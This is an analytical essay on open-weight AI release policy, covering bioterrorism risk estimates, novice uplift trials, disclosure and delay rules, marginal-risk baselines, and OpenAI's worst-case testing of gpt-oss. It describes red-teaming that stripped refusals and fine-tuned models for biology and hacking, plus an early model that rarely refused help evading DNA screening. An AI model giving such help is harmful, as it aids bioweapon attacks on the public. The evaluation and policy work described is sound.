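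Few people seem to want to kill as many strangers as possible, either. A reader of Greenblatt's post mentioned that the security expert Bruce Schneier used to run a contest for terrorist plots that would do great damage with few resources. Entrants thought of plenty, yet real terrorists hardly ever attempt such plots. Greenblatt agreed that this reduces the risk but said a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough for the small probabilities he had in mind. Some groups are also willing to try new tools. University of Cambridge researchers reported in July that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots to help design explosive devices.

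The best evidence on the other obstacle, a lack of skill, comes from trials with novices. In 2025 the organisation Active Site tested whether language models made beginners more successful at biology work in a real laboratory, and found no clear advantage. A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't easily get from written instructions. If so, even a far better chatbot might not help a novice much.

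SecureBio and RAND, two organisations that study these risks, then reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, they found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding the novices back. This makes the trial less reassuring, because developers can fix wrong advice and probably have fixed some of it since 2025. It is good evidence about models of Opus 4's generation but weaker evidence about Kimi K3.

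Models already seem to help with the work that people do at a desk. In a February 2026 study, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology tasks to do on a computer, and those with language models did considerably better than those with only the internet. The two trials are consistent, since someone can plan an experiment well and still fail to carry it out. Together they suggest that by 2025 models had removed the obstacle of planning experiments, but that the difficulty of carrying them out mostly remained.

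All this suggests that Greenblatt's figure is too high for the models he was writing about. But even a tenth of it would be 10,000 expected deaths a year, which is a lot to accept for cheaper software. The estimate would also have to rise again if later models give better laboratory advice.

It is unclear how soon that will happen. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model, which OpenAI released in November, was highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. Progress may be slower in biology than in hacking, or the tests may be getting too easy to show it. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times in September that he expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment" within a year.

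### What a few months can do

If it does, the developer could keep the model closed and give selected defenders access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. They could use it to find dangerous sequences that screening software misses and then update the software, which might take only weeks. The startup Radical Numerics already says its model can recognise both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. Software defences can improve nearly as fast in biology as in computer security, if somebody is required to use them.

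During those months the developer can also fix its own safeguards. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help getting around DNA screening. Before the release, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all of them.

Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data could delay the moment when open models reach the threshold. Greenblatt guesses that it might cut the risk by only a factor of two or three, since somebody could still train the model on the missing material. It's easier to give the model the material to read. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that knew nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when it had a text containing the answer. They aren't aware of any test of whether such a model would be as useful as a knowledgeable one for a long,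 difficult project. It may well not be, since human experts are better than beginners at searching for answers in their field.

A few months aren't enough to pass a law, build a vaccine factory or train hospital staff. Under Marks's rule, which delays release until the defences are ready, the developer of an open model at Opus 4's level would have had to wait until at least October 2027. Ngo's waiting period of a year or two would have ended by May 2027. An open developer may not wait at all, so governments have to start preparing before they know which model will be dangerous.

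The most useful preparations work whichever model an attacker has. Greenblatt thinks that much better DNA screening, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from amateurs, but he doesn't expect it to be enough once AI can substantially help with research into new weapons. Protective equipment is less sensitive to progress in AI, because a good mask filters an engineered virus as well as a natural one. Early detection, spare hospital beds and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine would also limit the damage from an unforeseen pathogen.

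Gronvall would spend more on vaccine research and hospital readiness, since both also help in a natural pandemic. A reader of Greenblatt's post calculated that, at the average rate since 1900, epidemics would kill about 2.4 million people a year in today's population. The 100,000 deaths Greenblatt expects from open models at this level would add about 4% to that. If better preparation cut deaths from natural epidemics by just 5%, it would prevent more deaths than that, even if no terrorist ever used an open model.

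## Release rules that compare a model with what already exists

A developer with a finished model wants to know whether it may publish the weights, and a regulator has to answer before anyone knows how well society's defences will hold. In *Thoughts on open source AI*, Marks proposed a procedure for this. He modelled it on computer security, where somebody who finds a flaw warns the people affected, gives them time to fix it and only then publishes the details. He imagines a company, Mesa, that wants to release a model named camelidAI:

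1. Testers evaluate the model. They look for serious new harms that people could cause with its weights, and they get every tool a future user will have, including further training and access to the best closed model. They might ask the closed model for a long list of ways an AI could seize power, then train camelidAI to carry out the steps.
2. Somebody discloses the results to the government, an independent monitor or the people at risk.
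3. Society makes itself robust. If camelidAI can write targeted scam emails as well as a human expert, for example, everyone needs a free tool that reliably catches them.
4. Once somebody certifies that society can cope with everyone having camelidAI, Mesa may release it. If Mesa publishes early, the law treats it as a bad actor and perhaps makes it liable for the harm.

Marks typed question marks where the names of the tester, the recipient of the warning and the certifier should be.

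The effect of the procedure depends on what the testers find. If camelidAI enables no serious new harm, Mesa can publish it at once, so the rule is simply "evaluate, then open source". If every strong model enables a catastrophe that nobody can prevent in time, the rule amounts to a ban on releasing them openly. Marks sees this as an advantage, because each side gets the policy it wants if its forecast is right. The rule also becomes a kind of ban if open models overtake closed ones, because society then has no stronger model to defend itself with. Mesa could then release a dangerous model only if that model could also reliably prevent the harm it enables.

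### Objections to the procedure

A commenter on the post expected the proposed rule to block nearly all future open releases, even of models far behind the frontier. Part of the problem is that testers can never show they have thought of every harm, because users can retrain a model, build tools around it and combine it with any closed model. The commenter doubted that even closed models would pass. A regulator could limit the testing by setting a list of harms and a budget for the testers, but then a model could pass because its most dangerous use wasn't on the list.

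The commenter also worried about small teams. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Nobody could evaluate all of those properly, and only a company as rich as Meta could afford to have its own models evaluated. Marks replied that the rule could apply only to training runs above a set amount of computing power. This would exempt nearly all the modified versions, as long as the original model's testers had allowed for how people might modify it. But the cut-off would have to fall as training methods improve.

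The remaining objection, that nobody has a reason to certify a model, is the hardest to answer. In computer security, the deadline pushes companies to fix their flaws. Marks sets no deadline, and he admits that other people could delay forever. An official who approves a model that later helps a terrorist will get the blame, while one who keeps asking for more evidence probably won't. Marks suggests government fines for companies that neglect needed changes. That might work for a DNA supplier that won't screen its orders, but it's hard to see whom to fine when the missing defence is a law or a vaccine factory.

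### A fixed delay instead

Richard Ngo's fixed waiting period would not need a certifier. He would impose it only if open models looked likely to catch up with closed ones. During the wait, defenders could use the new model, perhaps through the developer's servers. The developer could then publish the weights whether or not anyone had finished preparing. Z.ai did something similar voluntarily when it held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

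The waiting period adds to the existing lag. If open models are six months behind and the law requires a year's wait, defenders have 18 months from the day a closed model first reaches a capability. That's enough for a defence that takes nine months to build, but not for American DNA screening, which will take 29 months.

The faster progress is, the further the wait leaves users behind. If capability doubles every 12 months, the best closed model will be 2.8 times as capable as the open one when the open model's weights come out, compared with 1.4 times if there had been no wait. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the closed model will be 32 times as capable instead of 3.2 times. When progress is fast, the same rule therefore gives defenders a much bigger advantage, but it also leaves the public with a badly outdated model and gives developers more reason to ignore the rule or publish from another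 country.

### Marginal risk, and compared with what

A regulator could also ask how much worse a release would make things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 attacks of some kind would succeed each year if a certain new model were public:

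| Baseline | Attacks that would succeed anyway | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| The internet, without AI | 10 | 40 |
| Closed models with their safeguards | 20 | 30 |
| Existing open models | 45 | 5 |
| Closed models, ignoring their safeguards | 50 | 0 |

The comparison with existing open models is the best guide to what this release would change. The comparison with the internet shows how much all AI models together have added, which matters when a government decides how much to spend on defence. The comparison in the last row, with a closed model, is a mistake, even if millions of people already use the closed model and it is at least as capable. Its developer can still restrict or withdraw it, and better safeguards might cut the 20 attacks in the second row to five, but nobody can reduce the 50 in these ways.

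Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, make this point in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. The safeguards on closed models can fail, as they did when a man used closed models to break into 14 companies, so a fair comparison should assume that attackers have some, but not unrestricted, access to closed models.

Even a frightening result is hard to interpret without a baseline. Participants at one hackathon used a version of LLaMA-2 retrained on virology to get useful instructions for obtaining and releasing the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. Marks notes that nobody knows how much worse they would have done with only the internet. Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year does have a baseline, a world where only well-guarded closed models have the same abilities.

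The increase in risk should also be stated as an absolute number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also warns against including models that competitors are expected to release in the comparison, because each company could then justify acting recklessly by predicting that its competitors will too.

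Companies currently choose their own baselines. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, the world at an earlier date, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. Google DeepMind's safety policy formally lets the company justify a release by its marginal risk relative to competitors, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the policy a lower score for that.

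### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the most dangerous version of the model that an outsider could build. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this outsider as a skilled attacker who can spend millions of dollars on computing power but can't train such a model from scratch.

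The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. It soon refused almost nothing, and its other abilities stayed intact. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it practice problems, including laboratory procedures with errors that another model had inserted. For hacking, they trained it on 264 exercises from security competitions.

They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

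On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, but on most tests an existing open model was already at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to release. In further tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a web browser.

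The hacking training hardly helped. The retrained model still scored below o3, and none of the models could take over a simulated network without hints. Most of the retrained model's failures had little to do with hacking. For example, it wasted time on slow commands or gave up on a good approach too early. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. Someone searching public code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network could not.

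The researchers concluded that the release would add little risk, and OpenAI went ahead. The comparison with other open models probably overstates the added risk, because the researchers didn't retrain those models in the same way. The comparison with o3 understates it, because for biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker could get by tricking the public version. Real attackers would probably get less from o3, so gpt-oss could still have helped them even if it was slightly weaker than the version tested. The o3 result is more useful as evidence about absolute risk, because if o3 was below the High level, gpt-oss probably was too. But the researchers admit that they may not have got the most out of gpt-oss. Their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the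 original training data.

### How small increases add up

Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds only a little risk. Suppose a regulator approves any release that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk. If twenty releases in a row each add 5%, the regulator approves them all, and the risk grows to about 2.65 times its original level (1.05²⁰).

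The main objection to comparative rules is that they can let risk build up from one release to the next. Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially, and they call the practice "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" for open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that small increases can compound even if each one looks acceptable.

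Not every comparative rule has this problem. Ziosi and colleagues mention a European transport principle that a new system must not be riskier than the existing state of the art. If twenty new railways follow that rule, the risk stays the same or falls. The rule works less well for open models because one careless developer can raise the baseline for everyone. Once GLM-5.2 was public, the developer of an equally capable model could truthfully say that its release added almost no risk, even though open models had probably already passed the level at which Anthropic tightened its biology safeguards.

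In that situation, though, blocking the second model would make hardly anyone safer, because terrorists could already download the first, and it would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful model. This is the best argument for judging models by marginal risk.

A regulator can combine the comparison with a fixed limit on total risk. With a limit of 150 in the example above, the first eight releases pass and take the risk to 148. The ninth would take it to 155, so the regulator refuses it, even though it adds no more than 5%. If the total is already over the limit, the regulator can still allow models that add nothing, but must improve defences to bring the total down.

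The risk doesn't have to grow, either. If better defences cut the total by 5% between releases, the risk after twenty releases is about 95, slightly less than at the start. This is the timing reply in another form. The limit should apply to harm because a fixed limit on capability would not account for better defences, and neither does the threshold argument when it assumes that the danger threshold T(t) never rises.

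Nobody can measure the risk of a bioweapon to within 5%. When an estimate is uncertain, Raman and colleagues suggest that a regulator could go by either the average or the top of the plausible range. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points, and a trial finds that a model raises novices' success rate by 4, with a plausible range from 1 to 9. The model passes on the average but fails on the top of the range. For a release that nobody can undo, the top of the range seems the better choice. Raman and colleagues would also leave a larger safety margin for open models, for instance by setting the limit halfway to the ability of a human expert. They suggest drawing a firm line earlier for biological weapons than for hacking because physical defences take longer to build.

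Companies are far from defining an acceptable level of risk in terms that outsiders could verify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every developer it examined below 25% on this criterion.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI combines several of these ideas. It makes the amount of scrutiny depend on how a model compares with the best closed ones:

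| Capability of the open model | Scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Above the closed frontier | The most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release |
| Level with it | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below it | Simplified tests and self-governance |

Besides this comparison, Tse and colleagues base the release decision on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-funded attacker could get out of it with further training, and how much harm society can absorb. They then put the model in one of three zones. The developer can publish a green model in full. A yellow model should have a restricted or gradual release, for example to approved researchers first, and the release of a red model has to wait. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3's gradual release as a good example, though one of the framework's two sponsors made that model.

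Taking resilience into account improves on a fixed capability limit. Developers following the framework would also regularly review whether the risks of successive releases have added up. But the framework relies on an overall judgment rather than a numerical limit, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. It also leaves out the danger of people losing control of AI, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases it.

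The sliding scale of scrutiny works best when closed models' lead provides protection. Suppose the best closed model has a capability of 800, the danger threshold is 100 and a new open model is at 200. The open model gets the simplified tests because it is well below the frontier, even though its capability is twice the danger threshold. Thorough testing would presumably put it in the red zone, but simplified tests might miss the danger. Such a miss is more likely when progress is fast, because closed models then pull far ahead whether or not anyone has used them to build defences. If the frontier has stalled below the danger threshold, the scale instead requires more testing of harmless models.

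### What the different camps would do

People who want a ban above a fixed capability level don't need to predict how well defenders will do. AI Frontiers describes repeated bipartisan proposals in Congress that would license a frontier model for open release only if its risk was low, and would make it a crime to upload or even download unlicensed ones. Such a law makes sense if the danger threshold stays where it is, if open models will overtake it anyway, or if capabilities might jump too suddenly for anyone to test them. It makes much less sense if defences improve quickly, because it would keep blocking models that had become safe. An American law also couldn't stop Chinese companies from publishing their models in China.

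The same commentary argues for the opposite rule, which would allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It also objects to keeping open models behind the frontier, because everyone would then have to rent the best AI from a few large companies. Marks, by contrast, counts on a gap between open and closed models to protect people.

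This position assumes that evidence of danger will appear before a release does irreversible harm, which is plausible if progress is gradual. In August 2025 the commentary could still say that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. A year later, an open model could build working attacks on web browsers. The commentary accepts that governments might require outside tests before release, so it disagrees with more cautious people mainly about what to do when the results are unclear.

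Many of the largest technology companies took a similar position in July 2026. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposes "premature restrictions". Its signatories want protections that respond to demonstrated harms, and argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first to sign. Although Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models, they joined over the following days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison counted 235 signatories by early August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

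The letter's case is strongest in computer security, where attacks are frequent enough to provide evidence and a company like Hugging Face can defend itself with an open model. In biology, the first demonstrated harm could be a pandemic, and defenders with the same model as the attacker won't produce a vaccine in time. Waiting for proof is therefore reasonable only if dangerous capabilities arrive gradually and the early harms are small.

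Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Three days later Dario Amodei set out the company's position. He called harmless open models a public good and denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse by terrorists and criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and named biology as a field where the reverse may be true. He wants mandatory tests that exempt weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups.

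Amodei also called for tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. If they worked, both measures would keep Chinese open models further behind, which would help defenders as well as Anthropic's business. His plan assumes that tests can keep up with new capabilities and that China will eventually agree to them, which he thinks is possible because China also has reason to fear biological attacks. But he didn't say what should happen to a model that fails. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander called the statement ambiguous, because Anthropic supports open models without dangerous capabilities while the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. If developers may not publish a model that fails, mandatory testing could become a ban on the most capable open models.

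*Beyond the Binary* (2026) is closer to Marks's position. It calls for safety assurances and stronger societal resilience before powerful open releases, and treats the many weaker open models separately. It also warns that the lack of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety. It argues that the time for useful intervention is limited, so its plan depends on governments preparing faster than they usually do.

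Alexander thinks open models probably can't remain legal in the long run, but he doesn't want to spend political effort on banning them now. He argues that people who had resisted preparing for a disaster were eager to react after the September 11 attacks and Covid, so he expects governments to ban open models after a first serious hack or a small biological attack. He would save the effort for AI takeover, which may come without warning. Waiting also gives supporters of open models a chance to prove him wrong. He values what they want to protect, because people can truly own an open model, while a company can change the terms of a closed one at any time.

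The plan depends on a small disaster coming before a big one. Alexander himself objects that nobody may attempt an attack while AI goes from making bioterrorism twice as effective to making it a thousand times as effective. That increase is about nine doublings, which would take nine years if effectiveness doubles every 12 months, or 32 months if it doubles every 3.6 months. If someone attempts an attack once every five years on average, the chance of at least one attempt during the increase is 83% at the slower rate and 42% at the faster one.

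Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent too, and that hacking alone should alarm people. With one attempt a year, the chance at the fast rate would rise to 93%. But an attempt has to do visible harm to change anyone's mind, and he points out that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups is zero. An attack wouldn't set off the reaction he is counting on if it failed and never made the news, or if investigators never learned that an open model had helped.
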